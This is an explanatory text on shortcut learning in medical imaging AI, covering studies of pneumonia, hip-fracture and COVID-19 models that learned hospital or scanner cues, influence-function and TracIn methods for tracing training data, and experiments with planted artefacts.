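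Choosing what to split by also takes medical knowledge. The hospital is a sensible choice because it affects both how often the marker appears and how many patients are ill. Haziness on the X-ray would be a poor choice because pneumonia causes it. Among patients with equally hazy lungs, a real warning sign such as fever could look much less useful than it is.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

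A real study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, closely resembles the two-hospital example. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

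The AUC measures performance as the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the combined images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients reached an AUC of 0.861.

A neural network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone, where recognising the hospital could no longer help. On the Indiana X-rays it was 0.815, but this figure is imprecise because only 39 of them showed pneumonia.

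In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, and only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
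| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network seemed to perform better on images from the two hospitals the more unequal the hospitals were, but it performed best at Indiana after training on the balanced set. The number of training cases was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference.

A clinician looking at similar cases could have noticed part of the problem, because technicians had placed metal tokens on patients to mark left and right, and the tokens often differed between hospitals. But the images contained many other clues to the hospital. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A clinician who noticed the token and discounted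 it would still have been looking at cases selected partly because they came from the same hospital.

Splitting by hospital would not have removed every shortcut either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so air looked white. Zech and colleagues discovered this only by looking through the images. This suggests that examining cases can reveal a shortcut when the difference is as obvious as inverted colours.

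### Hip fractures and the scanner

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. Its model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The study also predicted, from the same images, which scanner had taken the X-ray (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

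To find out what the fracture model relied on, they built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike.

| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, including the scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

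Once the two groups matched on everything, the model did no better than guessing. To check whether matching this closely makes any fracture hard to detect, Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues. Its AUC stayed at 0.99, so matching does not always ruin a model's performance, although there were fewer variables to match on for the second model.

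Similar cases would probably not have exposed this problem. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the X-rays through a general-purpose network, the images clustered by scanner, and within each scanner by whether they showed the left or right hip. A patient's nearest neighbours would therefore tend to come from the same scanner. A radiologist might notice that the images looked alike, but would not know that fractures were more common among that scanner's patients, and could not tell an order's priority from the images. It would help to print beside each case the scanner, the order's priority, and the share of that scanner's patients who had a fracture. The matched test was possible only because the hospital's databases held these details.

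### COVID-19 models that learned the data source

In 2020, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images and 112,120 negative ones. Other researchers had gathered the positive images from scientific articles and websites, and the negative ones came from the NIH. The models performed well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, where the positives and negatives came from the same region, also did badly on images from elsewhere.

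Stratifying by source cannot remove the bias in data like these. Every patient in one source has COVID-19 and nobody in the other does, so neither source has patients both with and without the disease to compare. Researchers would need different data even if they knew exactly what the confounder was.

DeGrave and colleagues tested several suspected shortcuts by editing the images. Replacing the side marker on a negative image with one from a positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

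A clinician shown the nearest neighbours would easily have noticed some of these clues. Images taken from scientific articles often carried arrows and other annotations, so five neighbours with printed arrows would look suspicious. Shoulder height is just as visible, but radiologists see it vary every day and have little reason to connect it with the prediction.

Other differences between collections are even harder to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each designed to detect one kind of shortcut, and tested whether they could separate COVID-19 images from the rest. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful curation can help, although the result rules out only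 the kinds of shortcuts the networks were designed to detect.

### Signals that people cannot see

Shortcuts are hardest to find when experts cannot see them even if they know what to look for. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The models' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for chest X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

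Gichoya and colleagues looked for an explanation of how models predict race from X-rays but did not find one. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The models usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. They still worked on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable, and they did better than chance even on images of four by four pixels.

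This may not be true of every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race much less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart and did not generalise well to other institutions. Its experiments suggested that the models were detecting known confounders that differ between racial groups. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from just the vital signs in patient records.

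If a diagnostic model used such a signal, most of a patient's nearest neighbours might be of the same race. The images would not show this, but listing each patient's recorded race could. Even five neighbours of the same race, however, would not show that the model relied on race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on clinical tasks in which models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

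A shortcut can also seem medically reasonable. *RoentMod* (2025) added signs of disease to real chest X-rays and concluded from the responses of leading diagnostic models that the models may use one disease as a proxy for another. If a model inferred an enlarged heart from fluid around the lungs, for example, the similar training cases would all show fluid, and a radiologist could easily accept the fluid as a sensible reason for the diagnosis.

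### How common shortcuts are in recent models

The three studies of hospitals, scanners and COVID-19 date from 2018 to 2020, and the models they tested are now obsolete. Shortcuts have persisted in newer ones. In pathology, researchers have measured the problem directly in nearest neighbours. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten general-purpose networks for microscope slides on 2,000 small images, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each image they retrieved the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and calculated a robustness index:

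robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If an average of 30 neighbours shared the cancer type and 40 shared the centre, the index would be 0.75. Of the ten networks, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. For the other nine, a neighbour was more likely to share the centre than the cancer type.

De Jong and colleagues also examined cases in which the neighbours pointed to the wrong cancer. With the Phikon-v2 network, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the patient's own hospital, compared with the roughly 20% expected if the hospital had no influence. A pathologist using this network to look up similar cases would often get slides prepared in the same laboratory as the new slide, some of them showing a different disease.

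Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 20 networks in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* and introduced PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. They revised the index so that 1 is the highest possible score. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the networks scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Networks trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69. More data seems to help somewhat, perhaps because larger collections cover more laboratories, but no network was fully robust.

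For chest X-rays the recent evidence is less clear. An older network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with chest drains (tubes inserted as treatment) but only 0.770 in images without them. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gap for a newer model, 0.840 against 0.812. The newer model may rely less on drains, but labelling errors could also have made the gap look smaller. A network had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but mistakes like these put images with drains in the group without them.

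Pedersen and colleagues also studied the network layer by layer. Signs of reliance on drains appeared mainly in the later layers. Patterns that might come from the type of scanner appeared earlier, though the evidence linking them to the scanner was weak. If this is right, the choice of layer affects which shortcuts the nearest neighbours can reveal.

Average results can hide the patients for whom a shortcut fails, much as pooled rates hide the difference between hospitals. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained thousands of models and tested them in a new setting. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average performance there was high.

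### Locating and removing shortcuts

Some methods can locate shortcuts that people cannot see. OSCAR, a method from Achara and colleagues, compares three models. The first is the diagnostic model under test. The second makes the same diagnosis but is trained on balanced data, for example data in which the disease is equally common in men and women. The third predicts the patient's sex. OSCAR ranks the regions of the image by their importance to each model. If the diagnostic model's ranking is closer to the sex model's than the balanced model's ranking is, the diagnostic model is probably using features linked to sex, and OSCAR marks the regions responsible. The method requires training data that record each patient's sex.

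Methods for removing a known shortcut also need a label for the confounder on every training image. This is true of all the methods compared in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026), which tested them on a set of handwritten digits and two sets of medical images. One method, rebalancing, repeats cases from the rarer combinations of disease and confounder until the two are no longer correlated. Others divide the embedding into one part for the disease and another for the confounder, and penalise the network when the two parts carry overlapping information. Combining the two approaches worked best.

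Removing one shortcut can leave a related one behind. In the two-hospital archive, a developer who noticed the marker could repeat images until all four combinations of marker or no marker and pneumonia or no pneumonia were equally common. The marker would then be useless for predicting pneumonia. But pneumonia would still appear in 58% of the images from hospital A and 40% of those from hospital B, so a model could still improve its predictions by recognising the hospital from something else, such as the contrast.

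For pathology networks, developers can target the laboratory's influence more broadly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained existing networks to reduce the effect of stains and scanners. The PathoROB index rose for every network, by between 0.05 and 0.37, and tended to level off at about 0.9. In one of the benchmark's three data sets, the neighbours became slightly less likely to have the right biological class. Retrieving cases with a retrained network should give a pathologist a fairer comparison. But if the diagnostic model still uses the old embedding, the new neighbours will not show what that model relies on.

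*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proposes a method that would reduce the need for someone to think of the confounder first. The method breaks a chest X-ray network's internal activity into 12,288 features and keeps the 120 that best separate images with and without a collapsed lung. A language model then scores how likely each feature is to be spurious, without using any chest drain labels. The highest-scoring features serve as labels for reducing the network's reliance on them. The method still depends on the language model correctly identifying features that are not evidence of disease, which is harder when the feature is a plausible medical finding than when it is a tube.

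### The asthma case

Even data without shortcuts can support a dangerous conclusion. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a project from the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One data set covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions.

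Another program in the project learned simple rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so the researchers asked them about the rule. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals often sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. This explanation rests on the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals worked, because none of the 46 features in the data recorded the treatment patients later received.

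The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew ways to correct it, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. It had learned the pattern too, but they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

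Their caution was justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed the data with a newer kind of model whose results can be plotted as a separate graph for each feature. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843) and showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care.

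Showing similar cases would have made the problem worse. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient with asthma would have seen earlier patients with asthma and pneumonia, nearly all of whom survived. The nearest contrast case, a similar patient who died, would more often have been someone without asthma. All of these cases would be real and correctly labelled, and a doctor could conclude from them that the patient should be sent home.

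Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 1,000 patients with asthma had pneumonia:

| Care | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Sent home | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 75 (7.5%) |

A model that learns only from the bottom row would correctly predict a risk of 7.5%, which is below the average of 11%. But a doctor considering sending the patient home needs the 30% figure. Even 30% might be too low, because doctors would probably have sent home the patients who seemed least ill.

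The correlation between asthma and survival is genuine in the sense used so far, because it should hold for new patients at any hospital that treats asthma as intensively, and a test at another site would probably confirm it. Whether it is useful depends on the decision. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting costs should use it, since the insurer wants to know what will happen under normal care. A hospital deciding whom to admit should not use it, because its decision changes the care that produced the low risk.

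Clinicians can easily confuse these two uses. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, with an explanation that lists low blood pressure as the main factor. A clinician may conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure, but the explanation shows only that the model used the measurement.

Deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem, as Caruana notes, because a model could still partly recognise patients with asthma from related features such as wheezing. Splitting the cases by treatment would be a better start, but it requires a record of the treatment and enough comparable patients who went without intensive care. Few such patients exist because doctors had good reason to give patients with asthma intensive care, and withholding it just to collect data would usually be unethical.

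## Ranking cases by influence, and tests with planted artefacts

A doctor who looks up similar patients with asthma can see that most of them survived, but not which earlier patients caused the model to predict a low risk. To find out, researchers use influence scores, which estimate how much a prediction would change if developers removed one training case or gave it more weight.

The exact method is to delete one patient from the training data, train the model again and compare the two predictions. Doing this for each of the 2,000 X-rays in the two-hospital example would mean training 2,000 more models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimated the result without retraining, using a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

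### The influence function

Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, written θ) to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model is about one case. Its gradient, ∇L, gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. At the end of training, the gradients of the training cases average to zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters would lower the average loss further.

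Removing a case z upsets this balance, with three effects.

1. The gradients of the remaining cases no longer average zero, because the gradient of z is missing.
2. The parameters shift until the gradients balance again. The steeper the curvature of the average loss, the smaller the shift. A table of second derivatives called the Hessian, H, records this curvature, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature.
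3. The shift changes the loss for the new patient, in proportion to the gradient of that patient's loss.

Together, these steps give the influence function:

change in test loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training cases, z_test is the new patient, and ᵀ means matching entries are multiplied and the products added up. A positive result means removing the case would increase the loss for this patient, so the case helped the model, while a negative result means the case made the model worse.

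The test loss depends on the new patient's outcome, which nobody in a clinic knows yet, so the program can use the predicted diagnosis instead. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) defines its scores this way. A positive score then means that the model would be less confident in its prediction if it had been trained without that case.

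### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model predicts the same hospital stay of θ days for everyone, so θ is its only parameter. It was trained on 100 patients whose stays averaged 5 days. If the loss is ½(y − θ)², where y is a patient's actual stay, training gives θ = 5, the average. Each patient's gradient is θ − y, and the Hessian is 1.

A new patient stays 7 days, which gives a loss of 2 and a gradient of −2. For a training patient who stayed 25 days, the gradient is −20, so the estimated effect of removing that patient is (1/100) × (−2) × 1 × (−20), or 0.40.

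| Patient removed | Gradient | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed 25 days | −20 | +0.40 | +0.42 |
| Stayed 7 days | −2 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Stayed 1 day | 4 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The estimates are close to the actual changes. The patient who stayed 25 days has ten times as much influence as the one whose stay exactly matched the new patient's.

The Hessian matters when few patients determine a parameter. Suppose a second model has one parameter that applies only to patients with a pacemaker, and only 5 of the 100 patients have a pacemaker. The curvature would then be 0.05 instead of 1, so a patient with a given gradient would have 20 times as much influence. Koh and Liang describe this as less resistance to a change from the other training cases.

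### Influence without resemblance

The training cases that most influence a prediction can look quite different from the new case. Koh and Liang trained a neural network to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. Some of the photographs that most helped it recognise a fish showed dogs. When they trained a simpler model to tell handwritten ones from sevens, some images of sevens made it less likely to recognise another seven. A clinician could find a list of influential cases harder to interpret than a set of nearest neighbours.

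An influence ranking includes cases that count against the prediction. These are often cases that the model treats as similar to the new patient but have a different label, so they can serve as contrast cases.

Koh and Liang also used influence to explain errors in a medical model. The model used records of about 20,000 diabetes patients from more than 100 American hospitals to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The records included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned. The model trained on the remaining records made many errors on children in the test data.

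The model's weights did not make the cause obvious, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influence scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the prediction towards the error, while the fourth pushed it the other way.

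This shows that influence scores can expose a spurious correlation that comes from only a handful of patients. Koh and Liang had created the correlation themselves, but a developer who had never thought about children would almost certainly have noticed four of them at the top of the list.

The metal marker would be harder to find. Its correlation with pneumonia comes from hundreds of X-rays, so removing any one of them would barely change the model. The relevant effect is that of all of hospital A's patients together. Koh and Liang describe estimating the effect of such a group as an open question, because their method assumes that the model changes only slightly.

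### Cost and accuracy in deep networks

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to invert directly. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the new patient's gradient. The program calculates this product once for each new patient, then combines it with the gradient of every training case.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible average loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a network that had not converged, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

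In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found much less reliable results in other networks. They compared the ranking of training cases by estimated influence with the ranking obtained by retraining. In a small network that classified flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse.

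Accuracy also varied from one test image to another, so a hospital couldn't check the method on a few patients and assume it worked for the rest. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, even retraining gave noisy results, so there was no reliable standard for judging the estimates. These findings are from 2020, and approximations of the Hessian have developed since then.

### Tracing gradients during training

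Another approach follows the model through its training. A network learns in many small steps, and each step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a few training cases. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which credits each case with the fall in the new patient's loss during the steps that used it. For one step on a single case z, the estimate is:

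fall in test loss ≈ η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(z_test)

Here η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. There is no Hessian to invert.

Suppose the hospital-stay model starts training at 0 days with a step size of 0.01, and its first step uses the patient who stayed 25 days. The gradient is −25, so θ rises to 0.25. The loss for the new patient, who stayed 7 days, falls by 1.72. TracIn's estimate of this fall is 0.01 × (−25) × (−7), or 1.75.

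Calculating this for every step would mean replaying the whole training process. In practice, developers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and add up the estimates for those:

TracInCP(z, z_test) = Σ ηᵢ × ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z_test, θᵢ)

where θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i. This shortcut has a cost. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The underlying theory is also idealised. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of these methods, describes its assumption that training uses one case at a time as unrealistic, because training would be far too slow.

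TracIn also measures something slightly different from the influence function. If an archive holds 50 nearly identical X-rays, deleting one would change almost nothing because the other 49 would have the same effect, so the influence function would give each a low score. TracIn would instead score each X-ray by its share of the improvement during training. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it should also help with a shortcut that appears in hundreds of images.

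Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by giving 10% of a set of small photographs the wrong label. They then ranked the photographs by their influence on their own loss, since a model learns a wrong label mainly from the mislabelled image itself. More than 80% of the mislabelled photographs were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and one other method. They calculated the influence functions using only the network's last layer because the full calculation required too much computation. A hospital could use such a ranking to find X-rays with the wrong diagnosis, but it would be less useful for finding shortcuts, because the images that contain them are usually labelled correctly.

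### The pull of outliers

Influence functions tend to rank unusual cases highly. A training case that the model still gets badly wrong at the end of training has a large gradient, as the 25-day stay did, and can influence many predictions. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, found that influence functions often returned atypical photographs that seemed to have little to do with the test image. A radiologist might likewise be shown the same mislabelled X-ray for many different patients.

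A correction called RelatIF divides each score by the size of the change that the training case makes to the parameters. This favours cases that matter specifically for the new patient over cases that affect every prediction. Bacha and George used a simpler measure, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two cases. It ignores the length of the gradients, so it gives outliers no advantage.

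The images this measure ranked highest looked much more like the test image. That makes the list easier to understand, but it isn't evidence that these cases affected the prediction most. In the example, the patient who stayed 25 days did change the average more than anyone else.

### Planted artefacts in X-rays and dog photographs

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't already know about it. The experiments used hand X-rays showing children's stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

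The researchers planted an artefact in the training images of a single class, such as hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The artefact was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A model could then recognise that class by the artefact alone.

To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they took images that lacked the artefact and that the model had not assigned to the artefact's class. They then added the artefact and counted how many predictions switched to that class. The spurious score was the fraction that switched. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. The experiment therefore compared models that relied almost completely on an artefact with models that hardly used it, and many real shortcuts probably fall in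 between.

#### Results for three kinds of explanation

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps, concept scores and influence rankings. A concept score measures how strongly a prediction depends on a feature that the user names and illustrates with example images.

For the hand X-rays, they compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the artefact, on a scale where 1 means identical. When the test image had a tag, the maps of spurious models scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The maps also gave false alarms. Maps of normal models that did not rely on the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the ideal map for a model that did.

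Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes only if the user tested for them by name, and did not reveal the blur even then. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, gave no sign that anything was wrong.

When the test image carried the artefact, the influence ranking for a spurious model differed significantly from the ranking for a normal one, and more of the top training images also carried the artefact. When the test image was clean, the two rankings did not differ significantly. To detect the spurious correlation, the user therefore had to choose a test image with the artefact and then notice the same artefact in the training images.

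Because influence functions are unreliable in deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate each network and calculated these rankings from the linear model instead. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the rankings may not reflect all of the network's behaviour.

#### False confidence from matching diagnoses

Adebayo and colleagues compared the rankings by the share of top-ranked training images that belonged to the same class as the test image. Other researchers had proposed a high share as a sign of a good explanation, reasoning that a model should learn to recognise a disease mainly from patients who had it.

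For images with the artefact, the share rose when the model relied on the spurious correlation. The tag gives all the X-rays in its class a common feature that the model uses, so they dominate the top of the list. If every image in the class has the tag and no other image does, the share with the same class and the share with the tag are identical.

Training cases that share the predicted diagnosis could easily mislead a doctor. Suppose three of the top five cases for a normal model share it, while all five do for a model that relies on a tag. The second list looks more reassuring, although its model is much worse. Nearest neighbours can mislead in the same way, since an embedding dominated by a shortcut will also produce neighbours with the same diagnosis.

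#### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a model that identified dog breeds. They warned one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw predictions with a heat map, concept scores, influential training images or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

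| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants saw influential training images, their median rating was 3 for both the normal and the spurious model, with or without a warning. The spurious model's median was 4 without an explanation, so the images may have made people more cautious about it. But when participants had no warning, the images lowered the normal model's rating just as much. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the spurious model.

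Small differences in the table may not mean much. People who were warned but saw no explanation gave the spurious model a higher median rating than the normal one. A median also does not show how many people in each group spotted the problem.

The study is weak evidence about clinicians. Adebayo and colleagues describe the participants' experience with machine learning but do not report that any were clinicians, and the task involved dogs. A radiologist knows that a hospital tag is not a sign of disease and might notice it sooner, but radiologists also see tags on X-rays every day and are used to ignoring them. The decision was also different, because the participants were deciding whether to recommend a model, while a clinician usually has to decide whether to trust one prediction.

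### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

The results from Adebayo and colleagues depend on whether a developer is confirming a suspected artefact or looking for an unsuspected one. A developer who suspects the metal marker can choose an X-ray that shows it, rank the training cases by influence and count how many of the top-ranked cases also show the marker.

However, the developer can confirm the suspicion more directly by adding the marker to X-rays that don't have it and seeing whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their artefacts. Influence rankings add little when such a test is possible. They are more useful when an artefact is hard to add or remove, or when the developer wants to know which training images to correct.

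To find an unsuspected artefact, someone has to pick it out from everything else the influential cases share. This is especially hard when the test image is clean, and clean images would be common at a hospital that adopted the pneumonia model but did not use metal markers. At hospital A, where 90% of X-rays show the marker, a clinician would come across it without looking for it. But as with nearest neighbours, seeing it in all five top-ranked cases would not show that the model relied on it.

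Influence functions have had better results on text. Adebayo and colleagues credit Han and colleagues with showing that influence rankings can identify a language model's reliance on artefacts in its training data. They add that Han and colleagues already knew which artefact to look for, so this test also confirmed a known artefact.

### Regions of training images

Bacha and George combined influence rankings with heat maps in a method called training feature attribution. It marks the parts of a training image that affected the prediction for a new image, whereas an ordinary heat map marks parts of the new image itself. The method first calculates an influence score for the training image, then measures how much that score would change if each of its pixels changed slightly.

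The researchers planted a red square in the corner of training photographs of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The test photographs had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these errors, an ordinary heat map highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the new maps highlighted the square itself.

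This qualifies the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues, because the artefact was detected even though the test image did not contain it. The ranking alone would not have shown that the network relied on the artefact. If every sheep in the training data has a red square, any list of influential sheep images will show red squares, whether or not the network uses them. The map adds evidence that the training image was influential because of the square and not the animal.

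Bacha and George knew about the square because they had planted it, but the method received no information about it. The square was also easy to recognise, and they knew the prediction was wrong, which a clinician usually doesn't know. In a larger experiment with planted patches, the maps highlighted the patch more strongly as more of the training images contained it. But the test images in that experiment also contained the patch, and neither experiment used medical images.

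They also checked whether the highlighted pixels mattered. They kept only the top 10% of pixels in a training image, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network on the result for one more step. The loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The maps therefore contain information about influence, although this experiment measured only the effect of one extra training step, not of the original training.

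#### A method tried on chest X-rays

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, developed MOSAIC, a related method for models that process both images and text, and tried it on chest X-rays. MOSAIC separates the model's internal activity into thousands of features, most of which are inactive for any given image. It then divides the influence of a training case among these features and shows which image patches and words activate them. For a chest X-ray, it might attribute most of a training case's influence to one patch at the base of a lung and the word "effusion".

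MOSAIC's features were much more specific than those from an ordinary version of the technique. With one of the two chest X-ray models, an average MOSAIC feature was active across 9% of the image, compared with 58% for the ordinary version. Removing the features ranked highest for influence generally changed predictions more than removing the most active ones. In a test on questions about everyday photographs, removing 256 features changed 38.3% of one model's answers when Yao and colleagues chose them by influence, and 8.3% when they chose them by activity.

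These results show that the features matter to the predictions, but not that the method can find a shortcut. Yao and colleagues did not plant an artefact in the chest X-rays or search for one, so they had no known shortcut to test the method against. The chest X-ray models were also only about 43% to 45% accurate at classifying findings as absent, uncertain or present. Yao and colleagues list stronger checks against actual retraining as future work.

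### Searching for unusual patterns of reasoning

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) look for groups of images for which a model reaches the same diagnosis in an unusual way. Their method comes closest to finding unsuspected artefacts in medical images, though it does not rank cases by influence.

For each image, their program scores how much each of the network's internal features contributed to the prediction. It then groups images with similar scores, and experts inspect the groups that stand out. If the predictions for one group of melanoma images rely on features that respond to rulers, a dermatologist can see that the model is using the ruler rather than the skin. The program analyses one diagnosis at a time, because otherwise the groups might just represent different diseases.

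Pahde and colleagues tested this on skin photographs, images from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. They judged the method on artefacts they already knew about. Some were well documented, such as rulers beside moles and pacemakers in chest X-rays. The researchers had planted others, including timestamps, extra brightness, electrical noise and a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view.

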